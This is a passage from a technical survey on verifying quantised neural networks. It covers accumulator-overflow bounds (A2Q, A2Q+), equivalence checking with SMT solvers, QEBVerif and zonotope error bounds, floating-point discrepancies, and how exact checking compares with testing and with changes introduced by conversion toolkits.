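Σ_i |w_i| ≤ (2^(P−1) − 1) / 2^N.

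This is a severe limit. With a 16-bit accumulator and 8-bit inputs, the right side is just under 128, so the absolute values of a neuron's weights can add up to at most 127. If the neuron has 784 inputs, at least 657 of its weights must be zero.

To enforce the limit, A2Q splits each neuron's weights into a direction v and a size g:

w = g · v / Σ_i |v_i|

The absolute values of the weights then add up to g. Training adjusts v and g separately, and the method converts the limit to the scale of the weights and caps g at that value. It then rounds the weights toward zero, because rounding to nearest could push the sum of their absolute values back above the limit. The finished network cannot overflow on any input, so there is no need to search for a counterexample.

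A2Q was tested on two image classifiers and two networks that increase image resolution. With 16-bit accumulators, most lost less than 1% of their performance. On FPGAs, the method reduced the circuitry by up to a factor of 2.3 on average, compared with 32-bit accumulators, while the networks kept 99.2% of their floating-point performance. *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that 98.2% of the weights were zero on average in networks with 8-bit data and 16-bit accumulators. Such a network differs from its floating-point original in much more than rounding, so robustness results for the original are weak evidence that the quantised network is robust.

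The original limit is stricter than necessary. Suppose a neuron has weights of 90, −60 and 30, and inputs from 0 to 255. The weights' absolute values add up to 180, which gives a bound of 180 × 255 = 45,900, too large for a 16-bit register. But the inputs are never negative, so the sum lies between −60 × 255 = −15,300 and 120 × 255 = 30,600, which fits in the register.

Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, exploit this by making each neuron's weights add up to zero before rounding. The positive and negative weights then each account for half the total magnitude, and the limit becomes

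Σ_i |w_i| ≤ (2^P − 2) / (2^N − 1).

For a 16-bit accumulator and 8-bit inputs, the total may now be 256 instead of 127. The method was tested on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 4-bit weights and inputs. The floating-point network classified 76.1% of test images correctly.

| Accumulator | A2Q | A2Q with improved starting weights | A2Q+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
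| 14 bits | 73.8% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| 12 bits | 55.0% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

Networks rarely meet these limits unless they are trained to. In two smaller networks of the same family, about half of the neuron groups met the 16-bit limit before this training, and fewer than a tenth met the 12-bit limit.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so Colbert and colleagues (2024) introduced AXE, which applies such limits while quantising a model that is already trained. AXE also supports accumulation in stages, where the device adds a long sum in shorter pieces and then combines the results. Colbert and colleagues report that a version of Llama3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, kept up to 98% of the original's performance at predicting text with 16-bit staged accumulation.

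Xie and colleagues had earlier used training to make overflow rare instead of impossible. Their method simulates a 16-bit accumulator during training and counts the overflows. It narrows the range of the quantised values if any occur and widens it again if none do. MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier, reached 71.64% accuracy this way, compared with 71.80% in floating point. Some overflows still occurred on the test images, usually a few tens, though the outputs seemed correct.

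To find out how much overflow a network can tolerate, they then inserted overflows deliberately. When 0.05% of the results in any one layer of a classifier overflowed, its accuracy did not change. A network that locates objects in images became useless when 0.01% of the results in its last layers overflowed. These tests measure average performance, so overflows could still change the class that the classifier assigns to an individual input.

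### Wrap-around and saturation

When a sum overflows, the result depends on whether the hardware wraps around or saturates. In the first section's example, 15 + 2 − 4 in ⟨5,3⟩, wrap-around gives the correct total of 13 and saturation gives 11.875.

Wrap-around changes a number only by a multiple of 32, the width of the format's range, so the partial sum and every later sum differ from the exact ones by a multiple of 32. Only one number in the range differs from the exact total by such a multiple, so the final sum is correct if the exact total fits. Saturation discards the excess of 1.125, and no later addition can recover it.

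The comparison changes when the final total does not fit. If the last addition were 15 + 2, wrap-around would give −15, which a ReLU turns into zero. Saturation would give 15.875, the closest available value to 17.

Colbert and colleagues compared saturation with wrap-around on a single-layer digit classifier with 8-bit weights and black-and-white images. The classifier was 91.5% accurate with a 32-bit accumulator, and 19 bits were enough to guarantee no overflow. Below that width, saturation preserved more accuracy than wrap-around, but a network trained with A2Q for the same width did better than either. When they randomly reordered the additions in the saturating version, its scores and accuracy changed. The same network could therefore give different answers on two processors that add in different orders.

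### When a solver finds more than the bound

If the stored weights satisfy the bound, the accumulator cannot overflow, so no solver is needed to check for overflow. A solver is also unnecessary for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently, because adding the largest possible value of each term gives the exact maximum of the final sum, and adding the smallest gives the exact minimum, as in the example with weights of 90, −60 and 30.

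In later layers the inputs depend on one another because they are all computed from the same earlier values. For example, let x be a whole number between −100 and 100, and let two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each can reach 100, so the simple bound for their sum is 200, which is too large for a signed 8-bit register. But at least one of them is always zero, so the sum never exceeds 100. An SMT solver can prove this because its formula defines both neurons in terms of x. An engineer could use such a proof to justify a narrower accumulator without retraining the network.

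The bound applies only to the size of a sum, but a solver can also check whether an overflow ever changes the network's decision. If it never does, an engineer may accept it. For this check, the formula has to model the accumulator at its real width, such as 16 bits instead of the 26 that Giacobbe and colleagues would allow, and include its wrap-around or saturation. With wrap-around, the formula can still add the products in a balanced tree, because the order doesn't affect the result. With saturation, the order matters, so the formula has to add them in the same order as the device. If the device adds the products one at a time, the formula becomes the kind of long chain with which Boolector ran out of time on every network above six bits.

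## Asking whether the floating-point and fixed-point networks disagree

A counterexample for the fixed-point network does not prove that low precision caused the fault, because the reference network may fail on the same input. The two-input network of Sena and colleagues must output at least 2.7. With six fractional bits, its output is too low at (0.749, 0.498), although the exact output is 2.745. If the region also contains (0.7, 0.4), the solver may return that point instead. The fixed-point output there is 157/64, about 2.45, but the exact output is 2.5, which is also below 2.7, so more bits would not help.

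### Replaying the counterexample

The remedy that needs little computation is to run the reference network on the counterexample and see whether it fails there too. The result can depend on whether the reference network receives the original inputs or the values that the fixed-point program stored. At the original inputs, (0.749, 0.498), it passes, but at the stored values, 47/64 and 31/64, its output is 2.6875 and it fails. Running it on the original inputs tests the whole conversion, while running it on the stored values tests only the arithmetic after the program has stored the inputs. Even when the inputs are integer pixels, the two networks may scale them differently. In the digit experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the reference network divides each pixel by 255 and the quantised network divides it by 256, so the brightest pixel is 1 in the reference network and about 0.996 in the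 quantised one.

A replay classifies only the counterexample that the solver returned. If the networks share many failures, the user may have to exclude them one by one before finding a precision fault.

### One query for both networks

The alternative is to put both networks in the same formula. Let f be the reference network, f_q the quantised one and R the region of inputs. A decision flip exists in R if the solver can satisfy

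x ∈ R ∧ s = f(x) ∧ t = f_q(x) ∧ argmax s ≠ argmax t.

The lists s and t hold the two networks' scores, and argmax picks the class with the largest score, with a fixed rule for ties. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the networks choose the same class everywhere in R. This is called top-1 equivalence. An alternative that looks stricter, ε-equivalence, requires the networks' scores to differ by at most ε. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) presented a first SMT encoding of such questions for pairs of networks in general, and they expected network size to be a significant limit.

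For a property Q other than agreement, the last condition becomes Q(f(x)) ∧ ¬Q(f_q(x)), which finds missed violations. Moving the negation to the other network finds false alarms. In C, the missed-violation query for the two-input network might look like this, with the fixed-point output in sixty-fourths:

```c
float x1 = nondet_float(), x2 = nondet_float();
assume(x1 >= 0.6 && x1 <= 0.8);
assume(x2 >= 0.3 && x2 <= 0.5);

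assume(f_float(x1, x2) >= 2.7);
assert(f_fixed(x1, x2) >= 173);
```

The third assumption excludes (0.7, 0.4) and every other shared failure, but (0.749, 0.498) remains.

When a decision flips, the quantised network may be right and the reference network wrong. Equivalent networks may both misclassify the same input, so equivalence does not guarantee that either is correct.

### Why the combined query is harder

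The fixed-point half of the query consists of integer operations, which a solver can translate into Boolean logic. The reference half can use either exact floating-point arithmetic or real numbers.

Floating-point arithmetic also translates into Boolean logic, but the formula is much larger. Each addition has to compare exponents, align the two numbers, add them, shift the result and round it. A 32-bit float also carries 24 significant bits, three times as many as an 8-bit weight, and wider numbers slow the solver. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reports that dropping the lowest bit of every variable halves the solver's run time on average. The reference network's sums also cannot be rearranged into balanced trees, as fixed-point sums can, because a different order can give a different result.

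If the reference network is encoded with real numbers, it needs no rounding. But the solver must then combine one procedure for inequalities over the reals with another for bits, and the two networks share little besides the input and the final comparison. As a result, a contradiction that depends on both networks can take a long search to find. Even among bit-vector encodings, the choice affects how fast a solver runs. Giacobbe and colleagues, working on hardware designs, restructured each neuron's sum because negative numbers greatly slowed the solver Bitwuzla.

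These difficulties are practical, and in theory quantisation makes little difference. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for linear properties the problem stays in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as it does in exact rational arithmetic. Proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, as *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes, so no known method is fast on every pair of networks.

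### Choosing bit widths from counterexamples

*CEG4N* automatically chooses a separate bit width for each layer. In each round, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, proposes widths between 2 and 52 bits. ESBMC then searches near one sample of each class for an input on which the floating-point and fixed-point networks disagree.

In every experimental run that finished, the first candidate passed, so the results do not show whether counterexamples improve the choice. The method chose 4 and 3 bits for the two layers of an Iris network, and between 5 and 14 bits for the layers of five ACAS Xu networks. For digit classifiers, it finished when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could vary, but timed out when all of them could.

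The Iris network's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% even though the check had found the two versions equivalent. Both results can be true because the check covered only a small region around each of three flowers. The accuracy of one digit classifier fell from 92.0% to 86.7% in the same way.

The equivalence check also cannot detect errors from rounding or overflow during the calculation, because both C programs compute in double precision and differ only in their weights and biases. The two-input network has whole-number weights. If the fixed-point format stores them exactly, the two programs are identical and the check cannot find the violation at (0.749, 0.498).

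The paper also states the property in two ways. Its printed code compares the two networks' outputs. Its formal definition instead requires the quantised network to return the expected class, and assumes that the reference network returns that class throughout the region. If that assumption is false, a quantised network can satisfy the definition and still disagree with the reference network.

### Following the difference through the layers

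Another approach avoids a combined search by calculating how far apart the outputs can be. Computing a range for each network separately and subtracting can overestimate the difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. If two identical networks each output something between 0 and 1, subtraction gives a difference between −1 and 1, although the true difference is always 0.

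QEBVerif, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, follows the difference itself. Let w and x be a weight and an input in the reference network, and w̃ and x̃ their quantised counterparts. Then

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x.

The first term carries forward the error from the previous layer, and the second adds the error in the weight. The tool sums these terms over a neuron's inputs, adds the error in the bias, and allows half a step either way for rounding. It then works out how the activation functions change the difference. This takes many cases because a quantised neuron has both a lower and an upper limit, while an ordinary ReLU has only a lower one.

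In the paper's small example, a hidden neuron computes 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ in the reference network and 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, rounded to a multiple of 0.25, in the quantised one. Over the chosen region, the first value lies between 0.36 and 0.92 and the second between 0.25 and 1. Subtracting the first range from the second bounds the difference between −0.67 and 0.64. Tracking the difference directly through the computation gives a range of −0.194 to 0.133, which is a quarter as wide.

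The tool bounds the difference at this small network's output between −0.245 and 0.118. The region contains only 49 inputs, and evaluating all of them gives differences between about −0.152 and 0.002. The difference therefore stays within an error limit of 0.2, but the tool's interval is too wide to prove it.

In such cases QEBVerif switches to an exact method. It writes both networks as mixed-integer linear constraints, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and uses the solver Gurobi to search for an input whose error reaches the limit. Unlike an SMT solver that combines separate theories, this kind of solver handles real and whole numbers in one system of inequalities.

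The main experiment had 2,700 tasks on ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers, each with a one-hour time limit. Propagation alone proved 60.2% of them, and the exact stage raised the share of decided tasks to 88.6%. Giving the solver the differences already computed for the hidden neurons accounted for 79 of the additional tasks.

The tool has an interval version of the propagation, which uses plain intervals, and a symbolic version, which keeps bounds as formulas in the inputs so that common terms can cancel. On an 8-bit digit classifier with about 670,000 parameters, computing each network's range separately proved 1 of 150 tasks, the interval version proved 50, and the symbolic version proved 128.

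Tracking more detail does not always help. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu network in the smallest region, the symbolic version proved none of 25 tasks, while the version using separate ranges proved 15. With so few bits, the allowances for rounding are large and grow from layer to layer. The separate calculation benefits because a 4-bit neuron cannot leave its narrow range.

Rounding rules matter here too. For a smaller region in the same example, the paper reports a largest error of 0.067. One of the nine inputs puts a hidden neuron exactly halfway between two steps. The largest error is 0.067 if ties round up, but 0.071 if they round to the nearest even number, as in many programming languages. The paper's definition specifies rounding to nearest but not how to break ties.

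### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and a list of independent disturbances, each between −1 and 1. Suppose a = 2 + ε₁ and b = 3 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. Taken separately, a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 1.5 and 4.5, and these ranges only show that b − a is between −1.5 and 3.5. But both contain ε₁, which cancels, so b − a = 1 + 0.5ε₂ and lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

A layer's weighted sums turn one zonotope into another without any loss. Activation functions and rounding do not, so the method encloses their results in a sloping strip and adds a new disturbance to cover its width. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot treat rounding and clamping, which limits a result to the range from 0 to the largest stored value, as one operation. Their strip has the form

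y = λx + μ + eε, with ε between −1 and 1,

where x is the neuron's sum in steps and y is the rounded, clamped result. The slope λ, the offset μ and the half-width e depend on where the range of x lies.

For example, let x lie between −2.5 and 3, well below the upper clamp. The result is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the narrowest strip is 0.6x + 0.6 ± 0.9. Enclosing the rounding and then the clamping would need two new disturbances and give a half-width of about 1.08. The paper proves that its method gives the narrowest possible strip in every case.

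The strip still contains impossible values, such as negative results. A constrained zonotope excludes many of these by adding inequalities, here y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 3. Finding the final error bound then requires linear programming, which is slower than adding up the disturbances.

The experiment compared both kinds of zonotope with QEBVerif's symbolic propagation, leaving out QEBVerif's exact stage. It used ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with five region sizes around a single input point. The table gives the average width of the error intervals and, for the last two methods, the average time.

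| Radius, in 256ths | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 26 | 1108.4 | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave intervals about 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65–80% less time, although QEBVerif's intervals were narrower at 10 bits and radius 6. From radius 13 upwards, QEBVerif's intervals were narrower on average. Plain zonotopes took about two milliseconds.

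The reversal probably occurs because Debbas and colleagues bound the two networks with separate zonotopes and subtract only at the end. Much of the final width then comes from how far each network's output can move within the region. At radius 19, both zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding step shrinks by a factor of 16, so quantisation error can account for very little of their width. Giving both networks the same input disturbances made almost no difference to the average.

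Differential zonotopes avoid this problem by keeping a third zonotope for the difference between the two networks and updating it at every layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that this third zonotope stays at zero when the networks are identical. Extending the method to quantised networks would require a rule for the difference between a ReLU and a rounded, clamped value. QEBVerif provides such a rule for intervals.

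### What an error bound can settle

An engineer can use error bounds on every score to extend a proof about the reference network to the quantised one. A real-number verifier shows that the winning score leads every other score by at least some margin throughout the region. If that margin exceeds the sum of the error bounds on the winning score and the score it is compared with, no decision flip can occur there. The engineer can reuse the first proof for several number formats and recompute only the error bounds.

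If the bound is too wide, the method cannot determine whether the quantised network agrees with the reference network everywhere, and it produces no input to replay. QEBVerif's exact stage does return an input when the error can exceed the limit, but an error that large may not change the decision.

The narrowest average interval in the table is 1.4 wide. Proving even the loosest error limit that Zhang and colleagues tried on ACAS Xu, 0.4 in either direction, requires an interval less than 0.8 wide.

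Smaller regions give narrower bounds, so it can help to divide the region and check each part. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving the range of each gives 32 parts. Doing the same for every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image would give 2^784 parts, so for images the exact solver is usually the only option.

### The reference network is not one function

All these comparisons assume that the reference network has a definite output, but on real hardware the output depends on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, when computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating point, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Szász and colleagues built this sum into a digit classifier as a hidden switch, and the classifier was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other.

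Other switches responded to the order of additions. One network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations tested missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches. These networks were sabotaged, so the results show what is possible but not how much an ordinary network varies.

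Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found contradictions in networks without hidden switches. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be exact, and five ways of computing the same convolutional layers in PyTorch. For each test image, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier only just certified the network as robust. They then took the altered image closest to the decision boundary and made random changes of around 10⁻⁷ to its pixels, looking for a version that the running network misclassified.

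The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Each way of computing the layers had between 8 and 32 successes out of 64, and Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, had the most. The inputs were chosen to have nearly tied scores, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary images. The largest score gap the search overcame was about 0.0003, roughly a fiftieth of one step in a format with six fractional bits.

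Part of the discrepancy may come from the verifier, because solvers such as Gurobi compute in floating point. QEBVerif's exact stage uses Gurobi, as MIPVerify does, so its answers are also exact only up to the solver's numerical error.

Floating-point differences can change the quantised network itself, because the conversion program computes the integer weights in floating point. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the published 4-bit version of a language model with 335 arrays of weights. With the published instructions, a default build of the conversion program on an ARM processor matched 140 arrays exactly. Turning off contraction, a compiler setting that merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding, raised this to 260. All 335 matched once the program also used the number type recorded for each array in the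 published file. A checker should therefore read the integers from the deployed file instead of quantising the reference network again.

### Which reference to use

To find out whether earlier tests could have revealed a fault, an engineer should replay the counterexample on the software and hardware that ran those tests. A second replay in higher precision is a useful control. If the two replays disagree, the input is so close to the boundary that floating-point rounding could also explain the change.

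For a proof over a whole region, the real-valued network is usually the better reference, because its output doesn't depend on the order of additions and both QEBVerif and the zonotope method already use it. If the quantised output stays within e of the real-valued output, and the floating-point output stays within E of the real-valued output, then the quantised and floating-point outputs differ by at most e + E. E is normally tiny compared with e, but it must be established for each floating-point implementation, and Jia and Rinard warn that a bound for ordinary sums may not hold for Winograd convolution. A result from *CEG4N* applies to its double-precision C program, and applying it to a 32-bit PyTorch model would need a similar allowance.

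Jia and Rinard also suggest using quantisation to remove the ambiguity. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps, every exact sum of products is a multiple of the product of those steps. If that product is more than twice the largest floating-point error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value on any hardware.

When a requirement does not mention the reference network, as with a limit on an output, the engineer can check the fixed-point network directly and use the reference network only to find the cause of a failure.

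## What exact checking finds that testing misses

The earliest direct evidence comes from a 2020 experiment in which Giacobbe and colleagues examined a single small digit classifier with an exact checker, a proof over the real numbers, and an attack algorithm. No later study appears to have repeated all three on the same inputs.

### The digit experiment

The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. In floating point, it classified 94.7% of the test images correctly. The fixed-point versions, converted without retraining, used words of 6 to 10 bits, with 2 to 6 fractional bits, but kept the pixels at 8 bits.

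They then took the first 300 test images. An attacker could change each pixel by one grey level in the first 200 and by up to two in the other 100. They checked the real-valued network with Reluplex, a verifier for real arithmetic. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 with verdicts for the real-valued network and all five quantised ones. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

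| Word length | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 61 (25.0%) | 8 (3.3%) |
| 7 bits | 16 (6.6%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| 8 bits | 7 (2.9%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 9 bits | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 10 bits | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) |

In one missed violation, the 8-bit network classifies an altered digit as 7, although the floating-point network classifies it as 1 and Reluplex proved the real-valued network robust.

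The baseline here is a proof over the real numbers, not floating-point testing. It ignores floating-point rounding, which Manino and colleagues say is enough to invalidate many such proofs. In this experiment, though, the two baselines agree. On the floating-point network, the attack algorithm found an attack on every image that Reluplex had judged vulnerable, so floating-point testing with that algorithm would have missed the same violations.

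Even when both networks were vulnerable, an attack on one did not always work on the other. The attacks that Reluplex found failed on the 6-bit network for 1 image in 13 (8%) and on the 10-bit network for 4 in 20 (20%). The paper concludes that attacks have to be more precisely targeted at higher precision, but these samples are too small to show a trend.

### Plain errors among the missed violations

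The figure of 25% at 6 bits is weaker evidence for exact checking than it looks, because most of the missed violations are probably images that the quantised network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. The 6-bit network classifies only 179 of the 244 images correctly (73.4%) before anyone alters a pixel, and it is robust on 170 (69.7%). If a misclassified image counts as non-robust, then 65 of the 74 non-robust images are plain errors, and the network classifies the other nine correctly until someone alters them. At most nine of the 61 missed violations can therefore depend on an alteration. The remaining 52 or more, which account for at least 21.3 of the 25 percentage points, are errors that anyone would have seen by running the quantised network on the test set.

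The paper does not report this split, so it is an inference. Under the published definition, an image is robust if the network gives its altered versions the same class as the original, so a misclassified image could count as robust. However, a 2019 preprint by Giacobbe and colleagues reports the same percentages and requires the class to be correct. It also lists a run time of zero for misclassified images, which suggests that the authors recorded them as failures without running the solver.

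The same subtraction works at every word length. The last column shows how many of the remaining images the attack algorithm missed.

| Word length | Not robust | Misclassified unaltered | Correct but vulnerable | Missed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 74 | 65 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 bits | 33 | 20 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 27 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 bits | 21 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 21 | 11 | 10 | 0 |

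At least 3 of the 16 violations missed at 7 bits are plain errors, but at 8 bits and above, possibly none of the missed violations are. The 8-bit result, 7 of 244 images, may therefore be better evidence for exact checking than the much larger 6-bit result.

Excluding 56 images, however, may have led the experiment to understate how many correctly classified images are vulnerable. A misclassified image needs no solver time, so it is less likely to be excluded. The hard cases are usually correctly classified images near the limit of the network's robustness. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since the 6-bit network was 77.4% accurate on the full test set but 73.4% on the remaining 244 images.

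Training can remove most of the plain errors. A convolutional network in the preprint, trained with simulated 6-bit rounding, reached 98.47% accuracy at 6 bits, against 98.56% in floating point. It misclassified seven of 400 test images. The exact checker found attacks on five of the other 393 and ran out of time on 36. Testing on the same images could not have revealed those five attacks. It is unclear whether quantisation caused them, because Reluplex became numerically unstable on the reference network and gave no verdicts to compare.

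Another experiment in the preprint took an 8-bit neural controller trained to balance a pole on a cart and converted it to other word lengths. In simulation, the 8-, 9- and 10-bit versions all achieved the top score of 1,000, while the 7-bit version averaged 67.8 and the 6-bit version 17.5. Simulation alone was enough to reject the 7-bit and 6-bit versions. The solver also found that, from the allowed starting positions, the 9-bit and 10-bit outputs could differ slightly from the 8-bit ones, by up to about 0.1.

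### Against an attack on the quantised network

A fairer test of exact checking is to compare it with an attack on the quantised network itself. The comparison used the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly changes each pixel a little in the direction that most increases the network's error. Of the 244 images, exact checking found 3, 4, 2, 2 and 0 vulnerable ones that the attack missed at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits respectively.

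These numbers are small, but there were few attacks to find. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no attack. Across the five word lengths, there were 47 cases of a correctly classified but vulnerable image, and the algorithm missed 11 of them (23%). At 10 bits, where the median exact check took about nine hours, the algorithm missed none.

Rounding makes such attacks harder. Huang and colleagues point out that the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the attack. Their own attack rounds when it computes each layer but treats rounding as the identity function when it computes the gradient. This approximation is likely to be worse when the rounding steps are coarse. A different attack, or the same one run from several starting points, might have found some of the 11 missed cases, so those cases show the limits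 of one algorithm, not of fixed-point testing in general.

### A later comparison

Huang and colleagues checked larger digit classifiers that PyTorch had quantised to 8 bits, allowing alterations of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels, and counted the images whose verdict changed with quantisation. For a small convolutional network at 8 grey levels, quantisation changed the verdict for 42 of about 100 images, with 23 going from robust to vulnerable and 19 going the other way. In the earlier experiment, which allowed much smaller alterations, only 8 of 244 verdicts changed at 8 bits.

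The later counts may not compare the same images. The quantised network was vulnerable on 33 images. If 23 of those had been robust before quantisation, then 10 were vulnerable in both versions. Adding the 19 that became robust gives 29 vulnerable images for the reference network. Two unrelated lists of 33 and 29 images, out of the 98 in the results, would share about 10 by chance. At 12 grey levels, the same calculation gives an overlap of 41, compared with 40 expected by chance. An image close to the decision boundary in one version should usually be close to it in the other, so comparing the same images would show far more overlap. The most likely explanation is that the comparison used different images, or the same images in a different order.

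The totals for each network do not depend on this matching. They show that the reference networks were more robust to small alterations and the quantised networks to large ones.

### The gender gap in predicted grades

Exact checking can also answer questions for which a test set has no examples. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100. They used the same kind of two-copy formula as Baranowski and colleagues to search for the largest difference that gender alone could make to a prediction.

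| Word length in bits | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap | 22 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Average test error | 4.46 | 4.14 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.59 |

The average error hardly changes with word length and is highest at 10 bits, where the gap is smallest, so someone who chose a word length by test error alone would not notice that the gap varies. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 21 instead of 22, and the preprint, which used a differently trained network, reports 21 at both 6 and 7 bits. Neither version reports the gap for the reference network, so the seven-point increase from 10 bits to 6 is only a rough measure of what quantisation added.

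A solver was probably unnecessary here. The public dataset has five ethnic groups, six levels of parental education, and two options each for lunch and test preparation, which makes 120 combinations. Even if the network also takes each student's reading and writing scores from 0 to 100 as inputs, a short program could try all of the roughly 1.2 million pairs of students.

### Trying every input

Testing every possible input is as complete as a proof, and the tester can run the deployed code on the actual device. A proof relies on a formula whose rounding might differ from the hardware's.

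The time needed to test every combination of inputs depends on how many inputs may vary and how many values each can take. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, which a program that evaluates a million a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second. Five have about 1.1 × 10¹², which would take almost 13 days. An image in which every pixel can change has too many variants to test, but if an attacker may replace any two of 784 pixels, there are only about 20 billion, which would take less than six hours.

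Some networks checked with solvers are small enough to test on every possible input. At 12 bits, the Iris network of Sena and colleagues has six fractional bits, so each of its four inputs has at most 65 values between 0 and 1, which gives at most about 18 million combinations. Their collision-avoidance networks have five inputs with perhaps only 17 values each, or about 1.4 million combinations. Enumeration could have confirmed the solver's verdicts in both cases, including the odd ones.

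### Counting the inputs that fail

An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, so its result does not show whether random tests would have found the fault. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, by Downing, Eiers and colleagues, describes VerQ2, a tool that counts failing inputs. It follows each possible path through the network, where a path is defined by whether each hidden neuron is at zero, within its range or saturated. At the end of each path, a solver finds a failing input, excludes it and looks for the next, until none remain.

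One example uses two networks, in the fixed-point format ⟨4,4⟩, that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. Two of the measurements can each take 33 values while the rest stay fixed, which gives 1,089 inputs. The first network misclassifies 12 of them and the second 273. An ordinary verifier would report both networks as "not robust". But ten random tests would have a 94% chance of finding an error in the second network, while 100 would have only a 67% chance of finding one in the first.

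In a larger region, with 11 varying measurements, one network misclassified exactly 374 of 2,951,578,112 inputs. That is one in 7.9 million, so a million random tests would have about a 12% chance of finding any. A sampling method given half an hour per region could typically narrow the proportion of failing inputs to a range of about 0.2 percentage points, which is far too coarse to distinguish 374 failures from none.

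Downing and colleagues ran 160 such tasks on networks with at most 70 hidden neurons. VerQ2 gave an exact count in 119 of them, taking about a minute on average, and 114 of those had no failing inputs. The researchers estimate that enumeration would have taken more than 22 hours per task, assuming a speed of about 40,000 inputs a second. A well-optimised program should run networks this small much faster, so the solver's real advantage is probably smaller.

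Counting one input at a time works poorly when failures are common. In the other 41 tasks, VerQ2 could only establish a minimum number of failures, and the sampling method put the share of failing inputs 5.6 percentage points higher on average. So sampling measures common faults well, while a solver can find rare ones or prove that none exist.

A low count of failing inputs is also weak evidence about how a network will do in tests that are not random. An attack algorithm may quickly find a failure that random inputs would almost never reach, just as a constant input of 1 exposes the overflow in Abreu and colleagues' small filter. The count does not identify the cause of the failures either, because the study did not run the failing inputs on the floating-point networks.

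### Changed answers in larger models

For larger networks, the available evidence comes from running the original and quantised versions on ordinary inputs and comparing their answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common toolkits, then compared each decision with the original's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit floating point changed a decision, but the 8-bit versions of ResNet50 behaved very differently.

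| Toolkit | Changed decisions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |

The ONNX Runtime version lost the least accuracy but changed more decisions than two of the others. It changed about 320 decisions, correcting 102 errors and introducing 114 new ones, which nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure. The rest of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. On two networks designed for phones, 8-bit conversion reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 84 points, so any accuracy test would have caught the problem.

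When a converted network kept its accuracy, most of the decisions that changed were ones where the original network's top two scores were close, as expected from the error-bound argument. Rane used this to design a quick test, which selects the 200 images with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities before any conversion, then rejects a converted network if its decision changes on any of them. The test caught all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, with no false alarms on the 27 exact ones. With 200 random images instead, it caught 95%.

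This is the most efficient form of fixed-point testing, but it can miss unusual faults. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) also found that most disagreements involved uncertain inputs. The few that occurred where the original network was highly confident were all in 8-bit TensorFlow Lite models. Such a test also uses unaltered images, so it does not measure robustness to an attacker.

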